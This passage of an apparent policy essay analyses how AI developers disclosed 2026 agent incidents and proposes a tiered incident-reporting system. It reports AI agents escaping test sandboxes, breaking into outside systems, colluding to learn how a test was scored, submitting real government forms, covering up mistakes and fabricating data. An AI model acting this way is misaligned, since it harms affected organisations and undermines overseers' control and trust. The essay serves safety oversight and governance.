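Published figures for the delays conflict because people count from different points. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini breach, while TechRadar says Google took roughly four months to confirm it. Both can be right if Google learned of the May breach in about July and confirmed it in about September. OpenAI told Australia of the Medicare breach roughly a month after discovering it and 84 days after it happened.

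Much of the delay came before the companies discovered the incidents. Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. In the Australian case, roughly 54 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the smaller part of these delays, though better monitoring could have shortened the rest.

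The companies varied widely in how quickly they notified those affected once they knew about an incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its agents were involved, according to its technical report. Anthropic took three days to tell the organisations it could reach. OpenAI took a month to email Australia, and sent the message to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

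Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was trying to balance transparency against the need to understand petabytes of agent logs and work with the organisations affected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Those needs are a fair reason to explain an incident late, but they hardly excuse delaying the first notice, which American nuclear plants must give within hours.

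### What came just before each disclosure

Of the eight cases in the table, one became public because the victim spoke first and one because a journalist asked. Two were found in a search that began after a rival's disclosure. In three, the company approached the affected body without a known prompt. The Meta cases can't be classified because TechRadar names the company but gives no details.

This sorting is rough. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later a separate alert led OpenAI to examine its agents' activity, and it found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had stored. OpenAI might have disclosed its agents' role even if Hugging Face had said nothing. But by then the attack was public and Hugging Face was investigating,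 so staying silent would have been risky.

The two Anthropic cases that followed OpenAI's disclosure came from one search, so they are closer to one decision than two. The classification of three other cases as unprompted is the least certain, because all three became public after the Hugging Face breach, when governments and reporters were already asking developers what else their agents had done. If that attention counts as a prompt, none of the three was unprompted.

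Developers also don't control every disclosure, because outsiders who test a model have their own record of what it did. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test.

### One company's disclosure, another company's search

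OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's announcement prompted the search. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and within a day it had found the three breached organisations. The two it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

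This exchange is the best evidence of the year that rivalry does not only suppress reports. In the simple sharing game, a firm uses its rival's warning and stays silent. Anthropic used OpenAI's warning but also published its own findings, commended OpenAI and urged other developers to run the same search. However, this is a single exchange between two companies, and OpenAI disclosed its incident only after its victim had.

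Anthropic may also have had selfish reasons to disclose. OpenAI's announcement made outsiders more likely to look for similar breaches, which made silence riskier. It also meant that Anthropic would not be the only developer to admit to a breach, and could look better by comparison. Anthropic's July account listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, noting for instance that its models had used a connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. The account described the breaches as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

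In September Anthropic withdrew much of that description. Its models had said they believed they were in a simulation, and the company had taken this largely at face value. A closer study found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic blamed the error on its haste to disclose. Rivalry could have contributed too, since a company that publishes days after its competitor has an interest in appearing less at fault.

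One company's openness can also become a standard for others. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report and quarantined the model at the centre of its breach, and asked what Anthropic had done with its own. The office also asked again whether anyone had seen unusual activity before 23 July, a question Anthropic had not answered.

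Around late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It didn't describe these events publicly until August.

According to the second congressional letter, one of Anthropic's incidents happened in June. If OpenAI had told other developers in May what its team had seen, Anthropic might have checked its own test environments in time. The two companies' faults were different, but a check for unexpected internet access could have found either.

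OpenAI was much quicker to report the software flaw that the agents had used. It told the supplier on 6 July, a day after responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Software companies have an established custom for reporting flaws, but there was no comparable custom for reporting what the agents had done.

### Tens of thousands, eighty and thirty

Far more incidents occur than developers announce. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an evaluator would consider problematic. Several other outlets repeated the figure, but they all relied on Axios, which relied on unnamed sources, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

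The figure includes tests in which staff tried to make a model misbehave as well as real-world events, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. Most had done no known harm. Mills also explains that a low rate of attempts can produce such a large number over many runs. In one set of tests, where escaping its test environment was the only way to complete the task, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a company would reach 10,000 attempts after about 670,000 runs, and developers carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more.

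TechRadar's December tally is much smaller, at probably more than 80 cases, including the roughly 30 disclosed accounts. It draws on developers' reports and other documented instances. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The Mitiga executive who criticised the federal guidance wrote the article, which doesn't list the 80 cases.

Neither 38% (30 out of 80) nor 0.3% or less (30 out of tens of thousands) is a capture rate, because the figures count different things. One disclosed account can cover 20 visa applications or an attack by hundreds of agents, while the Axios figure may count each agent's run separately. The tally of 80 can include only documented cases, so it omits the undocumented ones that a capture rate is meant to reveal. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, used yet another way of counting when he spoke of "dozens" of cases in which OpenAI's agents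 accessed information without authorisation, according to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026).

In a later search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity, and an initial filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. After a second review, the company reported no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Because it used that severity as the threshold, outsiders can't tell how many milder incidents it found, or how many of those would have counted as near misses under a common definition.

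### Investigators by invitation

Some developers did more than publish their own account. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the Hugging Face breach on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

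The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) first said its models had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. This correction is useful to anyone trying to prevent a similar attack, and a company working alone might not have made it.

OpenAI set the terms, however. The investigators had six days on site, extended from two. They could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the warning signs in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the work, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment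 but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that needs the company's goodwill for its next investigation has a reason to be gentle. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticises OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing restrictive terms. The reader wants developers to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggests that the law should require it after severe incidents.

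The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR said a full investigation would require being able to run all the models involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff, and could take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. It is hard to know whether Anthropic offered more because OpenAI had offered less, but competition over openness would have this effect.

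The outside review was useful before it began, because Anthropic discovered while collecting material for METR in August that its first search had missed a group of transcripts. That group included the January incident.

### What would have come out anyway

A generous reading is that competing developers do disclose. Within about three months, OpenAI and Anthropic each described serious failures of their own products in detail, including mistakes by their staff, and gave outsiders access, even though the law probably required little of this.

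A more sceptical reading is that the companies admitted mainly what was likely to surface, and did so late and on their own terms. Hugging Face had already announced its breach. Google responded when the Wall Street Journal asked. About half of the incidents in TechRadar's tally had reached an outside party, who might have noticed and complained. The companies also chose how to describe the incidents. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, but said it did not consider any of this a breach, according to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026). Mills, by contrast, describes attempts to hack US government sites.

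Fear of exposure explains the timing of the disclosures fairly well, since so many came in the months after Hugging Face's announcement, but it explains their content less well. A spam filter had caught the false homicide tip before any investigator saw it, and the State Department had processed none of the visa applications. The organisations that Anthropic told in July had not known that anyone had been in their systems. Anthropic could probably have kept at least some of these cases quiet. On 16 September, OpenAI also disclosed six cases in which its models had, among other things, covered up mistakes and made up data, which can happen without an outside victim who could report it.

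So the sceptical reading is too strong if it means that developers disclose only what they can't hide. But the evidence comes from a few months of intense attention, so it's a weak guide to whether a developer would report the blocked deletion when attention was lower. It also covers only companies that disclosed incidents. TechRadar's list of those companies doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing companies had no incidents, didn't look for any, or found some and didn't disclose them.

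### Shareholders, regulators and plaintiffs

Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public by June 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and it filed publicly in October. A planned listing gives a company a reason to avoid bad news, which could lower the share price. It also gives the company a reason to disclose bad news early, because investors can sue if the offering documents leave out important facts. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip a few weeks before news of the public filing. That timing is consistent with wanting to disclose the incidents before the sale, but also with discovering the tip in late September and reporting it reasonably soon.

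An inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission would have a similarly mixed effect. It would make hiding known dangers riskier, because the commission can act against companies that hide them. But it would also give lawyers a reason to check every sentence of a voluntary report, because the commission could read it.

Lawsuits probably discourage candour more than they encourage it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that frank reports can help plaintiffs and prosecutors. OpenAI's report contains admissions they could use, such as the decision not to stop the test in June. OpenAI had hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep some of an investigation confidential in court. It published damaging facts anyway, but we can't tell from this how much its lawyers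 held back.

Developers that disclosed incidents received little credit for it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a tip the department had never noticed, and the department publicly called the delay "unacceptable". After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House demanded that developers report such incidents immediately. Both reactions are understandable, and the delay in Philadelphia was long, but a rival that found something similar and didn't disclose it would have avoided both.

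Anthropic plans to keep reporting unintended behaviour as it emerges, and has told the White House about the recent cases, according to Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. The company says it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. In September, OpenAI similarly promised to investigate and report cases in which its models act against human intentions. Each company will apply its own criteria, and either could narrow them later without a penalty.

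## A worked design for AI developers

The following example design combines published proposals. Nobody has adopted or tested this combination, and its deadlines and thresholds are invented where the proposals give none.

Most of this design comes from two proposals. Dixon and Frase, writing in 2024 for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a hybrid system with three channels: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Reports would follow a common classification and go to an independent outside body. A new agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents, and software might collect some technical data automatically.

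GovAI published its brief in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it
5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve
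6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The two proposals agree on independent investigation. They differ most on near misses, which GovAI would make reportable by law. Dixon and Frase define an incident as involving harm, and would use the voluntary channel for whatever the mandate leaves out.

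### Step 1: three tiers

The top tier is for serious incidents. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wants mandatory reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, would add model theft and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Because people can easily disagree about what counts as "loss of control", the design defines it as an agent entering someone else's computer system without permission, which an outsider can check.

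The middle tier covers control incidents, as October's federal guidance defines them, that aren't serious enough for the top tier. It also covers grave near misses, which are events that would have become serious incidents if one more safeguard had failed. All other near misses belong in the bottom tier, where reporting is voluntary.

A count of safeguards is easier to check than a judgment of how alarming an event was. A developer that claims a second safeguard would have held must be able to show that it was switched on and working, much as a nuclear plant can show that a second pump was available.

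Whether the middle tier should be mandatory is harder to decide. One argument for GovAI's position is that companies set their own reporting thresholds where it suits them. OpenAI knew that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring but chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, which relays a Reuters report. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It may have believed this, but outsiders couldn't dispute it until Reuters found out about the episode.

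Arnold and Llerena add that current American reporting triggers are backwards, because a developer must work out whether its model was deceptive, and whether the episode demonstrates greater catastrophic risk, before it knows whether it has to report. Often only an investigation can answer those questions, and the report is meant to start one.

The Future Society and the Frontier Model Forum would leave the reporting of near misses voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and could produce information that isn't very useful. He prefers to focus on critical incidents.

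The fear of a flood of reports is reasonable if every blocked command counts as an incident. Coding agents in one set of customer data requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, according to figures from the security company BeyondTrust reported in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* If a permission check stopped only one command in a thousand, it would block about 1,280, nearly all of them harmless. Serious cases appear to be much rarer, since Anthropic found three breached organisations when it searched its test runs in July.

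The design therefore makes the middle tier mandatory, but with limits intended to keep the volume down:

- An attempt to escape during a test designed to provoke escapes isn't reportable if the agent stays inside the outer boundary that the developer set for the test.
- The first notice is a short form. Arnold and Llerena argue that a light requirement can reasonably cover more events than an onerous one.
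- Once a developer has reported a grave near miss, it can put repeats with the same cause in a quarterly summary while it works on the fix.
- A developer that wrongly but reasonably treats an event as a lesser near miss pays no penalty, provided it kept the logs. This reduces the temptation to file everything defensively.

Even with these limits, people will sometimes disagree about which events must be reported. The regulator needs the power to change the list by rule, because some events will become too familiar to be worth reporting and agents will do things that nobody listed.

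Mandatory reporting applies to developers of frontier models and to outside organisations that test those models, since an outside evaluator may be the only one to see what happened. Anyone may use the voluntary tier, including a business that builds an agent on a freely available model. Matias and Zhang note that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded ones were designed for unconstrained environments.

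The developer must give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours after any employee has good reason to believe that one has occurred. For a middle-tier incident, it has six business days. In September, OpenAI set itself the same target for publishing cases that need little further investigation, and 12 business days for those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A confidential notice takes less work than a publication, so six business days should be feasible. OpenAI set no timetable for its most complex cases, but a law should, because those cases are likely to include the worst incidents.

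### Step 2: who receives the reports

A regulator can demand missing information and punish a company that withholds it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legal mandate on national security grounds, treating frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector alongside nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which the largest developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The main objection is that companies report less candidly to an office that can punish them.

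An industry group would understand the reports, and developers wouldn't be afraid to send them, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the system worked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the details of how members used the Frontier Model Forum's agreement were unclear. It would also be odd for a hospital or a small competitor to send a complaint about a large developer to a group that the developer belongs to.

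An independent body with no power to punish is the closest match to NASA's role in aviation. But it can't make anyone file reports, and it depends on others for funding.

Mandatory reports go to a regulator, and voluntary ones go to an independent body. A single receiver would spare companies from deciding where to send a report, but it would have to encourage candour and impose penalties at the same time. The split follows Wei and Heim's suggestion that a government with both goals might need separate systems for them. The regulator copies its reports to the independent body, which can then look for patterns across all three tiers, but the independent body doesn't share voluntary reports with the regulator.

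The design needs an exception for reports sent to the wrong place. If a company reports a serious incident to the independent body, the body tells the company to file with the regulator within a day, and forwards the report itself if the company doesn't. If an employee sent the report, the body forwards the facts without her name. This protects her more than NASA protects people who report accidents.

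In the United States, the obvious candidate for the independent body is CAISSI, the federal AI testing centre, but it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which would become the regulator under Anthropic's bill. The independent body and the regulator would then answer to the same cabinet secretary, whereas NASA is not part of the department that runs the FAA. CAISSI's annual budget is only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Reading agents' logs takes far more work than reading a pilot's one-page report, so the body would need a much larger budget, perhaps from a fee on developers.

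The White House has instead put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a federal reporting process, as Hoefer describes. The department, like the NSA, has its own interest in what AI agents can break into, so companies may be reluctant to send it anything the law doesn't require.

### Step 3: what a safe harbour covers

The engineer who found the blocked deletion needs protection mainly from her employer. Under the design, she can file a voluntary report without the company's permission, and the company may not punish her for filing or for an honest mistake that the report reveals. She loses this protection if she acted recklessly, caused the event on purpose or knowingly filed a false report. To keep trade secrets from leaking, the protection covers only reports to the regulator or the independent body, both of which must keep them confidential.

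The company's own safe harbour could take three forms. The narrowest bars others from using the report as evidence. A broader one also waives the regulator's penalty for the event. The broadest prevents people from suing over the event. Kolt and colleagues propose protection from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, which is closest to the narrowest form. GovAI recommends a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how much protection would change developers' behaviour.

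The case for separating reports from liability is that the most useful parts of a report can also do the company the most damage in court. Thierer warns that reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that it should reduce that risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably. This is convincing for a company that fixed the problem, but if a company reported a near miss, did nothing and later had the accident, its report would be strong evidence against it.

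Victims would lose that evidence under a safe harbour. Suppose the developer reports the blocked deletion in March, and in June another of its agents erases a clinic's records. The clinic wants to prove the developer knew of the danger. If the March report is secret and inadmissible, the clinic could lose a case it deserves to win.

A compromise is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The clinic could still obtain the logs from March and the engineers' emails, and question them about what they had seen. It would be worse off than with the report in hand, since it would have to know what to ask for. That loss seems acceptable for near misses that the company would otherwise never have written down, but not for events that have already harmed someone. The protection therefore shrinks as the event becomes more serious:

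- For a voluntary report, neither the regulator nor a plaintiff may use the report, and the regulator may not fine the company for the event.
- For a middle-tier report, the regulator waives its fine if the company filed on time and fixed the problem. Plaintiffs may not use the report.
- For a serious incident, there is no waiver, and people who suffered harm may use the report.

Recklessness, deliberate misconduct and concealment forfeit the protection in every tier. Kolt and colleagues would also punish negligent or deliberate misreporting and have approved auditors help detect it. Punishing only deliberate falsehoods would be wiser in the voluntary tier, because a penalty for carelessness would lead developers to have lawyers review each report again.

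The US government has tried both threats and leniency. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that the White House's October demand for incident reports came with a warning of consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that by November the Super Intelligence Force was urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, so its account needs confirmation. Even if it is right, private plaintiffs could still use the reports unless Congress passed a law. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes signs of possible supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but calls the evidence unclear. It doesn't mention a safe harbour for companies, which voters who distrust them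 could be less willing to support.

### Step 4: what to keep, report and withhold

*Beyond Predictable Paths* draws on 23 experts to list what investigators need to know about an AI agent after an incident. The paper is about attacks on agents, but it notes that its description of the agent may also suit incidents the agent caused. It distinguishes the evidence a developer logs from the part the developer discloses. In a system whose members are rivals, it helps to also separate what the receiver sees from what other developers see.

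| Evidence | Developer keeps | Receiver gets | Other developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, context and reasoning | The full record | The task and the part around the event | A general description of the task |
| Tools | Those available and those used, with versions and exact commands | Both lists and the relevant commands | The type of tool and what it did |
| Autonomy | What the design allowed and what happened in practice | Both | Whether a person approved the action |
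| Identity and delegation | Every user, agent and account in the chain | Their roles, without personal data | Nothing |
| Messages between agents | The full record | The relevant part | The pattern, if it contributed |
| Rejected commands | All of them | Those connected with the event | The kind of command and what stopped it |
| Model weights and checkpoints | Copies, for mandatory reports | Supervised access for investigators | Nothing |

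The distinction between available and actual autonomy matters because a company might describe an agent as supervised even though its supervisor approved everything without reading it. The chain of delegation shows whether the agent acted with its own permissions or a user's. If one agent passed the task to another, the record should also show which of them departed from the instructions.

The design requires developers to keep rejected commands and records of actions for two years, and longer if an investigation is open. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that this period can expire before anyone recognises a slow attack. It can also expire before anyone notices an agent misbehaving on its own. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time logs kept for only six months might have been deleted. Keeping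 logs longer takes more storage and leaves more private data for someone to steal.

The logs must also be kept where the agents cannot tamper with them. Under the October guidance, records should be tamper-resistant and time-stamped, and people and models from a different family should check the key facts, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A model's explanation of a closely related model's behaviour could be unreliable.

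Arnold and Llerena suggest questions for a mandatory report that would help explain the incident from this evidence. How hard was it for the agent to escape? What incentives did its task give it? How did the developer detect the problem, and how long did that take? Had anything similar happened before? When will the developer start using the model again, and with what new safeguards? The first notice needs to give only the time, what the agent did, who may be affected and whether the incident is still happening.

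A voluntary report has to be much shorter than a mandatory one, or few people will send it. Software could fill in the tools, permissions and rejected command from the logs, one use for the automated collection that Dixon and Frase propose. The engineer would add two or three sentences and check the report for confidential information.

Published totals can still reveal something about a rival's reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that a company could craft its own reports and combine them with the totals to learn about a competitor's incident. The independent body could make this harder by counting developers instead of reports.

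The independent body could turn each report into a test that rivals can use without learning whose agent was involved. For the blocked deletion, it might tell every developer to give an agent a routine clean-up task on a copy of a live server and check whether the agent tries to delete a database outside the task.

### Step 5: from a report to a fix

Dixon and Frase want a standing agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modeled on transport accident investigation boards. GovAI wants independent investigation to be required, including for near misses that are serious enough. The objection is that few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for a developer or depend on one for access to its models. A dedicated agency would take years to build.

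In the meantime, the regulator could keep a list of approved investigators and choose one for each serious incident. It could also order investigations of middle-tier events, particularly if several developers reported similar ones. The developer would pay but would not choose the investigator, limit the dates covered or edit the findings, except to remove security details and trade secrets with the regulator's consent. OpenAI placed much tighter limits on the outside review of the Hugging Face breach.

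Investigators need to know whose agent they are looking for. Hugging Face could describe the attack before it knew who was responsible, a problem that GovAI's recommendation on attribution addresses. Developers could label their agents' internet traffic with an identifier that the regulator could trace. An escaped agent might remove the identifier, so the developer's own network should add it at a point where the agent can't remove it.

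The developer then submits a plan for fixing the problem, and someone checks that the fix works. The October guidance suggests replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. It also warns against recovery methods that would reinforce the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it. For example, penalising a model each time a monitor catches it could teach the model to avoid the monitor.

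The receiver sends other developers an urgent warning as soon as it understands the danger, and the full lesson after the investigation. Kolt and colleagues point out that a developer might revise its safety levels or scaling policy after learning what another company's model could do. For the most dangerous faults, the regulator should be able to order every frontier developer to run a test and report the result, as the FAA can order airlines to check for a hazard.

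The choices in the five steps fit together as follows:

| | Serious incident | Control incident or grave near miss | Other near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| First notice | 24 hours | Six business days | No deadline |
| Full account | 60 days, with updates until then | 60 days, or a quarterly summary for repeated near misses | Short form only |
| Receiver | Regulator | Regulator | Independent body |
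| Notice to anyone affected | 24 hours | 24 hours | Usually nobody affected |
| Company's protection | None for the event | No fine if prompt and fixed, report barred from lawsuits | No fine, report barred from enforcement and lawsuits |
| Investigation | Independent | If the regulator orders one | None |
| What other developers get | Urgent warning, then findings | Anonymised lesson and test | Anonymised test |

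### A breach of an outside company

Suppose an agent in a hacking test finds a route to the internet and breaks into another company's servers. This is a serious incident because the agent entered someone else's system without permission. It is still serious if the model was unreleased or the agent thought the servers were part of the test.

The developer has 24 hours to notify the company and the regulator. If an employee saw convincing signs of the breach on Monday and a manager dismissed them, the deadline is still Tuesday. An honest mistake by the manager wouldn't justify firing him, but the developer could still be fined for reporting late. A full account follows within 60 days, and the regulator appoints an investigator.

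The developer gets no safe harbour for the breach itself, and the company whose servers the agent entered can use the report in a lawsuit. This might make the report less candid, so the investigator also needs the logs and interviews with staff. Rivals learn within days which kind of flaw let the agent out, so they can check their own test environments. They will probably also learn the developer's name, since the breached company may publish it.

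### A form on a live government site

Next, suppose a developer asks an agent to complete a practice copy of a government form. The practice page fails to load, so the agent finds the real form online and submits it, much as Anthropic's model did with visa applications. The design treats this as a control incident in the middle tier. The agent took a significant action that nobody had instructed, outside the limits of its task, though it didn't break in, since anyone may use the site.

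The developer tells the government department within 24 hours, while the department can still stop the form from going further, and sends the regulator the short notice within six business days. If the agent submitted 20 forms, one notice can cover them all, but it must give the number. If the same thing happens again after the developer claims to have fixed it, the developer must file a new notice rather than wait for a quarterly summary, because a control incident has consequences outside the company.

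Prompt reporting and a working fix protect the developer from a fine, but someone who was harmed, such as a real applicant whose name the agent had used, can still bring a claim. That person couldn't use the report in court but could obtain the record of what the agent submitted.

Other developers receive a test that doesn't name the company. They break the practice page on purpose and see whether the agent stops, asks for help or looks for the real site. The test reveals little about anyone's product, and it covers many tasks besides government forms.

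### A blocked attempt that touched nobody

The blocked deletion falls into the bottom tier. One safeguard kept it from becoming a control incident on the developer's own servers, which would have belonged in the middle tier, not the top one. If a hospital's emergency department had depended on the database to keep running, the same attempt would have been a grave near miss, and the developer would have had to report it.

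As it is, neither the engineer nor her employer has to file a report. Either may send the short form to the independent body, which gives the engineer a case number so she can find out what came of the report. Neither the regulator nor a plaintiff can use the report, and rival developers receive only the clean-up test.

The developer might still say nothing. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a contrasting case. In October an evaluation company, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task, and they went looking for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The agents attempted a common database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff. The episode harmed nobody, yet both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day. Neely attributes this to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish, though he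 acknowledges that both also had their reputations to consider.

The blocked deletion involves no other party. The design makes reporting easy and reasonably safe, and lets the engineer report without going through her employer, but it can't reproduce the pressure another party would create. Random checks of the logs come closest, because the independent body can at least use them to find out how many such attempts go unreported.

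### Signs that the voluntary tier is dying

A fall in voluntary reports is a warning sign if the log checks find as many near misses as before. The right response depends on who has stopped filing and what the remaining reports look like.

| Sign | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports fall at every developer, but near misses in the logs don't | Filing takes too long, or a court or agency has used a report | Shorten the form, or repair the safe harbour |
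| Reports fall at one developer after it disciplines someone | Fear of the employer | Investigate retaliation and publicise the outcome |
| Employees file, but their companies don't | Companies see a commercial risk that their staff don't | Release less detail to rivals, and sample those companies' logs more often |
| One developer supplies most of the reports | The others are taking lessons without contributing | Give detailed lessons only to contributors, but urgent warnings to everyone |
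| Reports become vague and oddly similar | Lawyers are writing them | Take more facts directly from the logs, and let engineers file without legal review |
| Trivial reports multiply while important ones disappear | Companies are filing to look cooperative | Stop crediting companies for volume |
| Serious incidents keep following near misses that nobody reported | The voluntary tier contains events that are too dangerous to leave there | Move that type of event into the middle tier |
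| Unread reports pile up | The independent body can't keep up | Add analysts, or pause the least useful categories |

Moving events into the mandatory tier could discourage the voluntary reporting that remains. If developers notice that reporting a new kind of near miss leads to a legal duty to report it, they have a reason not to be the first to report one. The regulator should therefore base such changes on serious incidents, investigations and random log checks, which don't depend on voluntary reports. It should also announce this rule in advance and keep to it.

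Some of these signs call for opposite responses. Releasing less detail reassures the companies that file reports, but it also makes the lessons less useful, and a developer that learns nothing useful may stop filing. The independent body could change one thing at a time and compare the following quarter's reports with the logs, but with only a handful of developers it would often be guessing. It could also ask engineers who used to file why they stopped, if it has kept a way to contact them without going through their employers.
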